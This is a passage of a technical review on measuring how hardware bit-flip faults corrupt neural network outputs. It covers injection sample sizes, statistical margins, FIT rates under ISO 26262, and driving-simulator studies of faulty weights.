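Evidence from outside machine learning points the other way. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors* (Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson, 2020) compared single flips with up to 30 flips per run in 15 general programs, such as sorting, image smoothing and route finding. The study varied both the number of flips and the distance between them over about 27 million runs. The SDC rate was more than 5 percentage points above the single-flip rate in only about 2 percent of the multi-flip configurations. Two or three flips were nearly always enough to reach the highest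 rate, and further flips tended to lower it.

The rate falls because extra flips make programs crash. Many registers in an ordinary program hold memory addresses. If a flip hits one of the upper 47 bits of the address in a load instruction, the program crashes soon afterwards about 93 percent of the time. Each extra flip is another chance to hit an address and crash the program, so an error that would have been silent is detected instead.

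A vision network spends most of its time multiplying and adding data, so this effect should be weaker. The exceptions among the 15 programs support that explanation. In a basic mathematics program, single flips rarely caused a crash, and multiple flips raised the SDC rate by up to 17 percentage points. In the Ranger tests, which corrupted only the network's computed values, the SDC rate in unprotected classifiers also rose with every added flip.

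The criterion used by Sangchoolie and colleagues also limits how much extra flips can raise the corruption rate. They compared outputs bit by bit, so one slightly wrong number already counted as silent corruption. In a program that computes a cryptographic checksum, single flips corrupted the output up to about 75 percent of the time. A vision network masks most small errors, so a fault that produces larger or more numerous errors can raise its rate much further.

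Finally, the two lines of research inject different faults. The general programs ran on an ordinary processor, where even several flips changed only a few bits in one program's registers. An ordinary processor has no warps, so the flips did not replace a result in 32 threads at once. Real hardware faults may differ in the same way. Tung and colleagues cite reports that 72 to 98 percent of bit-flip corruptions on ordinary processors involve a single bit, compared with less than 40 percent in their simulated GPU.

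## How many injections does a trustworthy rate need?

About 10,000 random injections are enough to measure an SDC rate to within one percentage point, however large the network is. That precision is ample for a rate of 20 percent but too coarse for a rate of 0.3 percent, which takes more than 100,000 injections to measure to within a tenth of its value. These counts account only for the error from selecting faults at random. The choice of images can add a larger error, which more injections don't reduce.

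### Why researchers rarely test every flip

The ImageNet version of AlexNet has 61 million weights. At 32 bits each, there are about 1.95 billion possible single-bit flips. Testing each flip on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 98 trillion runs, or roughly 3,100 years at 1,000 images per second.

Testing every possible fault is just feasible for small networks. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, tested every permanent fault in the weights of two CIFAR-10 classifiers. ResNet-20 has 268,346 weights of 32 bits, and each bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1, which gives 17,174,144 faults. Running each fault on 10,000 test images took about 37 days. MobileNetV2 has 141,029,376 such faults and took about 54 days.

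### The sample-size formula

Most researchers draw a random sample of faults instead. In *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009), Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues complained that articles never stated how much confidence such samples deserve, and they proposed a way to calculate it. The number of faults to inject is

n = N ÷ (1 + e² × (N − 1) ÷ (t² × p × (1 − p)))

where

- N is the number of possible faults,
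- e is the margin of error, so 0.01 for one percentage point,
- t is a constant for the confidence level, 1.96 for 95 percent and 2.58 for 99 percent,
- p is the expected share of faults that corrupt the output.

Nobody knows p before the experiment, so researchers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For AlexNet's weights, a margin of one point and 95 percent confidence, t² × p × (1 − p) is 0.9604, and the formula gives

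n = 1.952 billion ÷ (1 + 0.0001 × 1.952 billion ÷ 0.9604) ≈ 9,604

The size of the network hardly affects how many injections are needed. ResNet-20 has less than a hundredth as many possible faults as some larger networks, but it still needs 9,599 injections. The number drops noticeably only when there are few possible faults. With 50,000 possible faults, for example, the formula gives 8,057.

The expected rate matters much more. For large networks and 95 percent confidence, these are the approximate sample sizes:

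| Expected SDC rate | For a margin of one percentage point | For a margin of a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,150 | 1,540 |
| 2% | 750 | 18,800 |
| 0.3% | 115 | 128,000 |

The small injection counts in the middle column for low rates give imprecise results. A measured rate of 0.3 percent, give or take one point, could mean almost no corruption or about four times as much as measured. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about the common five-point margin in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*. Around an estimate of 0.16 percent, that margin covers everything from 0 to 5.16 percent.

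### What 3,000 injections can and can't settle

Many of the experiments described so far used 3,000 injections per network or per location. At a rate of 20 percent, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 3,000) = 0.0143

or 1.4 percentage points either way. At a rate of 0.3 percent, the same calculation gives 0.2 points, so the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. That rate represents only nine corruptions, too few for the approximation to work well. An exact calculation gives about 0.14 to 0.57 percent.

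Chance can explain a twofold difference between low measured rates. If one study finds five corruptions in 3,000 runs and another finds nine, the true rates may well be equal.

Sampling error can't explain a tenfold difference between rates. If the true rate were 2 percent, 3,000 injections would produce about 60 corruptions, and the count would rarely fall outside the range from 45 to 75. A rate of 20 percent would produce about 600 corruptions, and a rate one-sixtieth of that would produce about ten. Gaps this large must come from differences in the experiments or, as with the AlexNet entry in the 2025 table, from a mistake in reporting.

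### Thousands of flips on ten images

The margin formula assumes that every run is an independent draw. In the Ranger experiments, Chen and colleagues spread 3,000 or 5,000 flips per network over only ten images. They report 95 percent margins of up to 1.46 points for the classifiers, about what the formula gives for 3,000 independent runs. Those margins don't include the uncertainty from sampling only ten images.

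That uncertainty can be large because faults change the predicted class of some images more easily than others. In *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2021) measured the gap between the top two class scores in fault-free runs. Faults changed the predicted class more often when this gap was smaller, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

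Take a network in which a flip corrupts the answer 10 percent of the time for half of all images and 30 percent of the time for the rest. The average rate is 20 percent, and the images' own rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. If m images receive k flips each, the margin is approximately

1.96 × √(0.1² ÷ m + 0.15 ÷ (m × k))

The 0.15 is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.3 × 0.7, the variation between flips on the same image. The same 3,000 flips then give very different margins:

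| Images | Flips per image | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | ±6.4 points |
| 300 | 10 | ±1.8 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | ±1.4 points |

With ten images, even a million flips per image would leave a margin of 6.2 points. The real spread between images could be smaller or larger in the Ranger tests than in this example. A margin of six points would make it hard to compare Ranger's unprotected networks, but it would be too small to explain the difference between a rate of 2 percent and one of 20 percent.

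Using only correctly classified images may lower the rate, and it also affects some networks more than others. It excludes few images for Ranger's LeNet, which classifies 99.2 percent correctly, but almost half for SqueezeNet, which classifies 52.9 percent correctly.

One solution is to report two rates, as in *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025), a study of anomaly detection on satellites. The first rate uses a fixed set of correctly classified samples so that models can be compared, and the second uses a separate set for each model to reflect that model's own accuracy.

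### One fault on thousands of images

A weight fault can stay in place while the network processes a whole dataset, so a study can have far more runs than faults. In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) injected about 16,640 weight faults into each of several classifiers and ran every fault on 10,000 images. The stated margin of error, one percentage point at 99 percent confidence, is based on the number of faults, not on the roughly 166 million runs per classifier.

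The researchers counted the results in two ways. One figure is the share of all runs that ended in a misclassification because of the fault. The other is the number of faults that did so for at least one image. These are the results for four networks on CIFAR-10, with the number of faults converted to a share:

| Network | Share of runs | Share of faults that were critical for at least one image |
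|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.34% | 7.0% |
| VGG11 | 2.18% | 4.9% |
| ResNet18 | 2.46% | 5.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.49% | 9.7% |

LeNet is by far the most robust of the four networks by the share of runs but the second worst by the share of faults. The rankings differ because a critical fault in LeNet changed the answer for only about 5 percent of the images on average, compared with about half in ResNet18. These averages come from dividing the share of runs by the share of faults. The share of runs is comparable with an SDC rate from experiments that use one image per fault. The share of critical faults can only grow as researchers add images, because each new image gives a fault another chance to change an answer.

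Bellarmino and colleagues wanted to find those critical faults with fewer images. They needed nearly all 10,000 when they added images in random order, but found the critical faults much sooner when they started with the images that were hardest for the network to classify. Hard images are useful for that search, but they would overstate the average SDC rate because the network's answers change most easily on them.

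### Different weights, different averages

A network's overall rate depends on whether researchers sample its layers equally often or in proportion to their size. The number of bits per value and the time each value spends in memory also affect it.

Suppose a network has two layers. Layer A holds 9,000 values of 8 bits each, and 1 percent of bit flips there corrupt the output. Layer B holds 1,000 values of 32 bits each, and 10 percent of bit flips there corrupt it. Values in layer A stay in memory ten times as long as those in layer B.

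| Every one of these has the same chance | Weight of A : B | Average SDC rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 1 : 1 | 5.5% |
| Value | 9 : 1 | 1.9% |
| Bit | 72 : 32 | 3.8% |
| Bit at each moment | 720 : 32 | 1.4% |

The last row fits particle strikes in memory best, because the longer a bit stays in memory, the more likely it is to be hit. Running more injections does not make any of these averages a better estimate of another.

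Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, measured the effect of leaving out the time weights in ordinary programs. A flip has the same consequence at any moment between the writing of a value and its next use, so researchers can save work by testing each such interval once. They then have to count the result in proportion to the interval's length. For one test program, 41 percent of faults caused a failure without these weights and 12 percent with them. (Failures here include crashes.)

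Even correct weights don't make percentages comparable between programs of different length. Schirmeier and colleagues added four instructions that do nothing to a tiny program, and the share of harmless faults rose from 62.5 to 75 percent. The program was no safer, because the new instructions added only harmless faults and the number of harmful ones stayed the same. In a real example, a protection method cut the share of harmful faults from 12.9 to 1.2 percent, but the protected program ran about 32 times as long, and the number of possible faults that would cause a failure rose almost sixfold. A protected vision network that needs more time or memory could look safer for the same reason.

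### Samples checked against every fault

Ruospo and colleagues tested every stuck-at weight fault in ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2, which let them check how well samples reproduced the full result. In their 2025 study, 1.16 percent of the faults in ResNet-20 and 1.11 percent of those in MobileNetV2 changed the top class.

One of the two stuck-at faults at each bit has no effect because the bit already holds that value. Counting only the faults that change a bit doubles the rates, to about 2.3 and 2.2 percent. These are close to the 1.8 to 2.4 percent that Geissler and colleagues found for random weight flips in larger FP32 networks, though the studies may combine results across images differently.

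If every fault is equally likely to be selected, the sample-size formula works for the rate of a whole network, even though some bits are far more dangerous than others. It doesn't guarantee the same precision for each part of the network. For ResNet-20, a margin of error of one percentage point at 99 percent confidence takes 16,625 faults, but only 27 of them fall in the first layer, where the margin could be as wide as 25 percentage points.

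Ruospo and colleagues compared four ways to sample ResNet-20, each designed for a margin of one point at 99 percent confidence:

| Where they applied the formula | Faults injected | Share of all faults | Average margin per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the whole network | 16,625 | 0.1% | 1.57 points |
| To each layer | 307,650 | 1.79% | 0.19 points |
| To each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 28.45% | 0.06 points |
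| To each bit position in each layer, with an estimate of p | 207,837 | 1.21% | 0.08 points |

The last method saves injections by replacing the conservative p of 0.5 with an estimate for each bit position. Ruospo and colleagues calculated how much flipping that bit changes the network's weights on average, accounting for how often the bit is 0 or 1, and scaled the result to a value between 0 and 0.5. The lowest fraction bits hardly change a weight, so they received few injections, while the most disruptive bits still received the full sample.

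For MobileNetV2, this method needed 778,951 faults, or 0.55 percent of the total. The percentage is smaller mainly because the network is larger, and the number of faults needed per group hardly grows with the number of weights. In *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs* (2023), Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys also sampled layer by layer, at the same margin and confidence level. They injected about 292,000 faults for LeNet-5 and 2.1 million for ResNet-18.

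The 2023 study's margins for MobileNetV2 look too small. It reports an average margin of 0.01 percentage points from sampling about 15,500 faults per layer. At a rate near 1.1 percent, that many faults should give a margin of about 0.2 points, as they did for ResNet-20. The 0.01 figure might instead be the average distance from the exhaustive result. Either way, the errors are well below the target of one point.

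A target margin of one percentage point is still wide when the rate is about 1 percent. In a 2025 study, Ruospo and colleagues tested a method that starts with a small sample, estimates the rate and then calculates how many more faults to inject. In one run on ResNet-20, 670 faults gave a rate of 1.32 percent with a margin of 1.14 points. Another 206 faults brought the estimate to 1.28 percent and the margin to 0.98 points. The method met its target with 876 faults, but the interval ran from 0.3 to 2.3 percent.

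Narrower margins required far more faults. On average, the method needed about 70,000 faults for a margin of 0.1 points and 5.3 million, or 31 percent of all the faults in ResNet-20, for a margin of 0.01 points.

A margin of error applies only to the set of faults it was calculated for, so a study that tests every fault in some configurations and a sample in others can't report one margin for all its results. *Silent Blindness* (2026), a study of malware detectors built into hardware, tested every fault in 101 configurations and a random sample in 27 others. It reports a margin of at most one percentage point for the sampled configurations and none for the study as a whole.

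### Grouping values that respond alike

Sampling by layer and bit still mixes values that react very differently to the same flip, such as 0 and 0.5 when the top exponent bit flips in FP32. *TreeFI* reduces the number of injections by separating such values:

1. Run the network without faults and record how often each value occurs in each layer.
2. For each layer and bit position, divide the values into intervals in which a flip changes the number by a similar amount.
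3. Give each interval a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the size of that change relative to the layer's largest normal value.
4. Inject more faults into intervals that are common and whose risk score is close to 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict.
5. Measure the failure rate in each interval and average the rates, weighted by how often the interval's values occur.

Suppose 90 percent of a layer's values lie in an interval where a given flip changes the class 1 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent lie in one where it does so 50 percent of the time. The layer's rate for that bit is

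0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 percent

A plain random sample would put only a tenth of the injections in the smaller interval. The best division puts about 36 percent there and reaches the same margin of error with roughly a third as many injections in total. The weights in the last step correct for this uneven sampling, which would otherwise give the smaller interval far too much influence on the estimated rate.

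The researchers checked the method on ResNet8, a classifier small enough for them to test every activation flip on 5,000 images. They compared it with the two sampling methods by Ruospo and colleagues:

| Method | Injections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TreeFI | 34,934 | 28 minutes |
| Estimated p for each bit (2023) | 740,354 | 7 hours 13 minutes |
| Repeated small samples (2025) | 979,021 | 9 hours 35 minutes |

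All three methods had average errors within the target of one point. TreeFI had the smallest errors in the most failure-prone layers and for the top exponent bit. Compared with the 2023 method, it needed 44.9 times fewer injections on average for activation faults in five networks, and up to 72.1 times fewer in DeiT-Small, a transformer for ImageNet. For weight faults, it needed only 11.2 times fewer on average, because weights vary less than activations, so grouping them helps less.

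The evidence for TreeFI's accuracy is narrower than the evidence for its speed. Only the tests of activation faults in ResNet8 compared it with an exhaustive result. For weight faults, TreeFI's average difference from the older methods was at most 0.044 percentage points, but those methods also rely on sampling. For DeiT-Tiny, the 2023 method took 111 hours to finish three layers, so the comparison covers only those layers.

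In that comparison, the rates for individual layers differed somewhat. The estimates matched when the researchers applied TreeFI's frequency weights to the older method's results. Much of the difference therefore came from how the methods averaged their results, so more injections with the old weights might not have removed it.

Meeting the one-point target also depends on the two parameters that control the risk score. The researchers tried 88 combinations, and 28 missed the target for at least one layer and bit position. The failures occurred when the score changed too abruptly from low to high risk, which left some intervals with too few injections. Every combination with a gradual change met the target.

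## How often would such a corruption happen in operation?

The accelerator that Li and colleagues simulated in 2017 would produce about 157 silent corruptions per billion hours when running ConvNet and about 3 when running AlexNet, if nothing protected the chip's memory. These figures combine the SDC rates with an estimate of how often faults occur.

### From an SDC rate to failures per hour

The conversion adds up the contributions of all the components:

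FIT = sum of (raw fault rate per megabit × size in megabits × SDC rate)

The raw fault rate is the number of bit flips per billion hours, whether or not they do any harm. Li and colleagues use 20.49 FIT per megabit. The global buffer holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits, and its SDC rate is 69.70 percent for ConvNet and 0.16 percent for AlexNet:

ConvNet: 20.49 × 6.125 × 0.6970 = 87.5 FIT

AlexNet: 20.49 × 6.125 × 0.0016 = 0.20 FIT

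At 87.5 FIT, a single device would suffer about one silent corruption every 1,300 years of continuous operation. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would have about 32 a year. At 0.20 FIT, the same fleet would have about one every 14 years.

These are the results for the whole accelerator, with 16-bit fixed-point numbers:

| Component | Total size (megabits) | ConvNet (FIT) | AlexNet (FIT) |
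|---|---|---|---|
| Global buffer | 6.1 | 87.47 | 0.20 |
| Filter memories | 4.6 | 62.74 | 3.00 |
| Image registers | 0.25 | 3.57 | 0.00 |
| Partial-sum registers | 0.50 | 2.82 | 0.006 |
| Arithmetic latches | Not given | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| Sum | | 157.4 | 3.2 |

A large component can dominate the total FIT rate even if its SDC rate is lower. In ConvNet, a flip in a filter memory is slightly less likely to corrupt the output than one in an image register, but the filter memories cause about 18 times as many corruptions because they hold about 18 times as many bits. AlexNet's filter memories have an SDC rate of only 3.17 percent, yet they have a higher FIT rate than ConvNet's partial-sum registers, whose SDC rate is 27.98 percent.

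The published FIT rates for the three small buffers are consistent only with an accelerator that has 168 processing units, the number in the original Eyeriss chip, but Li and colleagues list 1,344 for the scaled-up version they studied. With 1,344 units and the listed buffer sizes, the totals would be about 640 FIT for ConvNet and 24 FIT for AlexNet.

The formula may also overstate the FIT rate, because it counts every bit in a component but uses an SDC rate measured only over activated faults. If half of the global buffer held data the network no longer needed, its actual FIT rate would be half the calculated one.

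### Where the raw fault rate comes from

All these results are proportional to the rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, which was projected, not measured. Li and colleagues started from a published measurement of memory made in a 28-nanometre process. They multiplied it by 0.65 to correct a mistake they had found in that paper, which its authors acknowledged. They then projected the result to a newer 16-nanometre process using a trend in the same paper.

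The size of that last step is unclear. The original measurement appears as 157.62 "FIT/MB", and 157.62 × 0.65 ÷ 5 gives 20.49. The projection assumes that a bit in the newer process flips a fifth as often if MB stands for megabit, or 1.6 times as often if it stands for megabyte.

*Diverse Redundancy & Testability* (Saxena, 2021), a set of slides on NVIDIA's automotive hardware, gives newer but rougher figures. It puts the raw rate in the tens of thousands of FIT for temporary faults and in the hundreds for permanent ones. These are apparently totals for a whole chip or computer, so they can't confirm or correct a rate per megabit, but they do show how many faults have to be masked or caught. At a raw rate of 20,000 FIT, an SDC rate of 0.3 percent would give 60 silent corruptions per billion hours.

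### The budget of 10 FIT

Many of these studies compare their results with a limit of 10 FIT from ISO 26262, the international safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles. The standard sorts safety-critical functions into levels from A to D, with D the strictest. Saxena lists these targets for random hardware faults:

| Target | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of permanent faults | 90% | 97% | 99% |
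| Coverage of temporary faults | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Coverage of latent faults | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Hardware failures | 100 FIT | 100 FIT | 10 FIT |

Latent faults do no harm by themselves but stay hidden. For example, one might disable a safeguard that the car will need later.

The 10 FIT limit therefore applies only to level D, and it comes with a separate requirement to cover 99 percent of faults. Researchers also disagree about what the limit includes. Li and colleagues apply it to soft errors in the chip that runs the network, and repeat this in their 2025 retrospective. Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech describe it as a limit for the system. In Saxena's table, it applies to random hardware failures in general, including permanent faults.

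If the 10 FIT limit applies to a whole system, it also has to cover the other chips, the sensors and the wiring, and permanent faults count towards it too. Even if it applies to a single chip, the accelerator is only one part of that chip. AlexNet's 3.2 FIT would be about a third of the chip's limit, and ConvNet's 157 FIT would be almost sixteen times the limit.

The agreement on the number is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues cite a 2016 keynote by Saxena as their source for it.

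For scale, Saxena converts the fatal crashes on US roads in 2015 into 283 to 566 FIT, roughly 28 to 57 times a limit of 10 FIT. The two can't be compared directly, because most corrupted frames would not cause a fatal crash.

### What error-correcting memory removes

Standard error correction stores a few check bits with each word (a fixed-size group of bits), so the hardware can repair one flipped bit per word and detect two. If error correction protected every buffer in the simulated accelerator, only the faults in the latches would remain, at 0.84 FIT for ConvNet and 0.002 FIT for AlexNet.

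Protecting every buffer would take many check bits, however, because the hardware reads the small buffers in short pieces and each piece would need its own. Protecting only the global buffer would remove 56 percent of ConvNet's silent corruptions but only 6 percent of AlexNet's, because most of AlexNet's come from the filter memories.

For the small buffers, Li and colleagues propose their detector for out-of-range values instead. They estimate it would lower the accelerator's rate from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT with FP32 numbers and from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT with FP16. These totals exclude the control circuits, the main memory and the processor that sends work to the accelerator, which were not simulated.

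Tests on real automotive hardware support the value of error correction. *Resiliency of automotive object detection networks on GPU architectures* (Lotfi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2019) examines object detectors for cars. The 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues summarises the probability that a fault reaches the output as "very low", without giving a number. Saxena, a co-author of the 2019 study, reports neutron-beam tests of object detection equivalent to 2,000 years of natural radiation. With error correction on in both the main memory and the on-chip memory, the tests produced no silent corruption.

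Zero events in 2,000 years still can't show that a chip meets a limit of 10 FIT. When a test produces no events, the upper 95 percent limit on the true rate is about three divided by the test time:

3 ÷ 17.5 million hours = 171 FIT

The limit would be even higher if the 2,000 years include the tests without error correction. A test that found no silent corruption would have to cover about 34,000 years of natural radiation to show a rate below 10 FIT.

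Other beam tests did find silent corruption with error correction enabled. *Analyzing and Increasing the Reliability of Convolutional Neural Networks on GPUs* (Santos, Pimenta and colleagues, 2019) reports that error correction sharply reduced silent corruption on NVIDIA GPUs but not the critical errors, which matches the later YOLO results. The automotive hardware may have had additional protection, or its tests may have been too short to catch a rare event.

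Error correction also turns some silent errors into detected ones, and the car then needs a way to keep driving. Saxena considers a computer with 200 FIT and an identical backup that takes over whenever the first one detects a fault. If the first computer detects 99 percent of its faults, the undetected 1 percent leaves about 2 FIT. If it detects only 90 percent, about 20 FIT remain, twice the level D limit.

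Permanent faults are harder to catch this way, because some lie outside the circuits that error correction and parity checks cover. Saxena proposes testing the chip whenever the driver switches the car on or off, and repeatedly during the drive. The tests during the drive have to find a fault before it can do harm, which in the slides' example means within 100 milliseconds. A car at 75 miles per hour travels 11 feet in that time.

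### Does a wrong frame survive tracking?

At 30 frames per second, 100 milliseconds covers three frames, and a soft error in an activation corrupts only one of them. Driving software usually passes the detector's output to a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame and can ignore a box that appears in only one frame. The SDC rate per image therefore overstates how often such a fault affects the car.

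A permanent fault can produce the same false object in frame after frame. Qutub and colleagues tested this with YOLOv3 on a video of 126 frames, about four seconds of driving. They injected 1,000 permanent faults into activations and 1,000 into weights, one at a time, and left each in place for the whole video.

They then ran a simple tracker on the errors. It counted a false object as persistent at a given pixel if the object had covered that pixel in at least 10 of the last 15 frames. Those 15 frames span half a second, which they estimated to be the critical time for reacting to a false object. To allow for movement, the tracker also counted earlier false detections up to 50 pixels away.

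| Persistent false objects | Activation faults | Weight faults |
|---|---|---|
| Of any size | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Covering more than 15% of the image | 0.9% | 2.9% |

To save time, the researchers simulated only exponent bits stuck at 1 and rescaled the results to all 32 bits of an FP32 number. The weight result fits the pattern from single flips. When the top exponent bit of a weight was stuck at 1, a persistent false object appeared 96 percent of the time, which comes to 3 percent when divided by 32. On average, these false objects covered more than 81 percent of the image. Objects persistently went missing much less often.

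These rates are for bits stuck at 1. If bits are equally likely to get stuck at 0, and that does no harm, the average rate would be half as high. The use of a single short video is a greater limitation. Another street scene could give different results, as could a more elaborate tracker.

The experiment is also relevant to soft errors in stored weights. These persist until someone reloads the network, so a tracker receives the same stream of errors as it would from a permanent fault.

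### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

Even a persistent error affects the car's motion only if it changes what the steering and braking software does. Two studies from 2026 measured this effect in driving simulators by flipping bits in stored weights.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Its network predicts the car's path from camera images and other sensor data. They flipped two bits per run, either at random or after a search for the most harmful ones. The search builds on earlier work by Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues and has three steps:

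1. Rank the weights by their influence on the predicted path and keep the top 100.
2. Flip the candidate bits in those weights one at a time, and keep the flip that pushes the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction, such as to the left.
3. Repeat the search for the second bit.

In some runs, the flips took effect at a random time. In others, the software waited until the car was close to the vehicle ahead or to the edge of its lane. Each run lasted up to 60 seconds, and each row with chosen bits summarises 400 runs:

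| Flipped bits | Unsafe distance | Lane departure | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Random bits, random time | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Chosen bits, random time | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Chosen bits, chosen moment | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. The results with chosen bits describe a worst case or a deliberate attack, so they don't give the probability that a random fault causes a collision.

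The random flips don't give that probability either, because Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in those runs. If the flips could hit any bit at random, about 6 percent of pairs would include a top exponent bit, the most harmful bit in FP32, so random faults could be noticeably more dangerous than the table suggests.

Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because standard error correction can't repair them. But it would still detect two flips in the same word, and it would repair each of two flips in different words, so the results apply mainly to memory without error correction.

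In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) studied a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. They first flipped one bit in each of the network's 7.94 million weights and measured the error in the detected lane centre on a few still images. They then simulated 23 seconds of driving with each of the 1,000 worst faults in each of nine combinations of road and weather.

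The car left its lane in 14 of the 9,000 runs, 2 of them in daylight, 3 at night and 9 in rain. Hegde and colleagues report that the steering controller masked 99.1 to 99.8 percent of the faults. Those percentages match the counts if each condition had 1,000 runs, but each had 3,000. If the counts cover all 3,000, the controller prevented a lane departure in 99.7 to 99.9 percent of the runs.

That is a high share for faults chosen as the worst, but the selection may have missed the most dangerous ones. The researchers flipped only the "most significant bit" of each weight, which in a floating-point number literally means the sign bit, not the top exponent bit.

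Staying in the lane is also a lenient criterion. At night, with another vehicle moving into the lane, 70.2 percent of the faults increased the largest steering angle to more than 1.5 times its fault-free value. Some faults in the night and rain tests also caused acceleration strong enough to count as uncomfortable for passengers.
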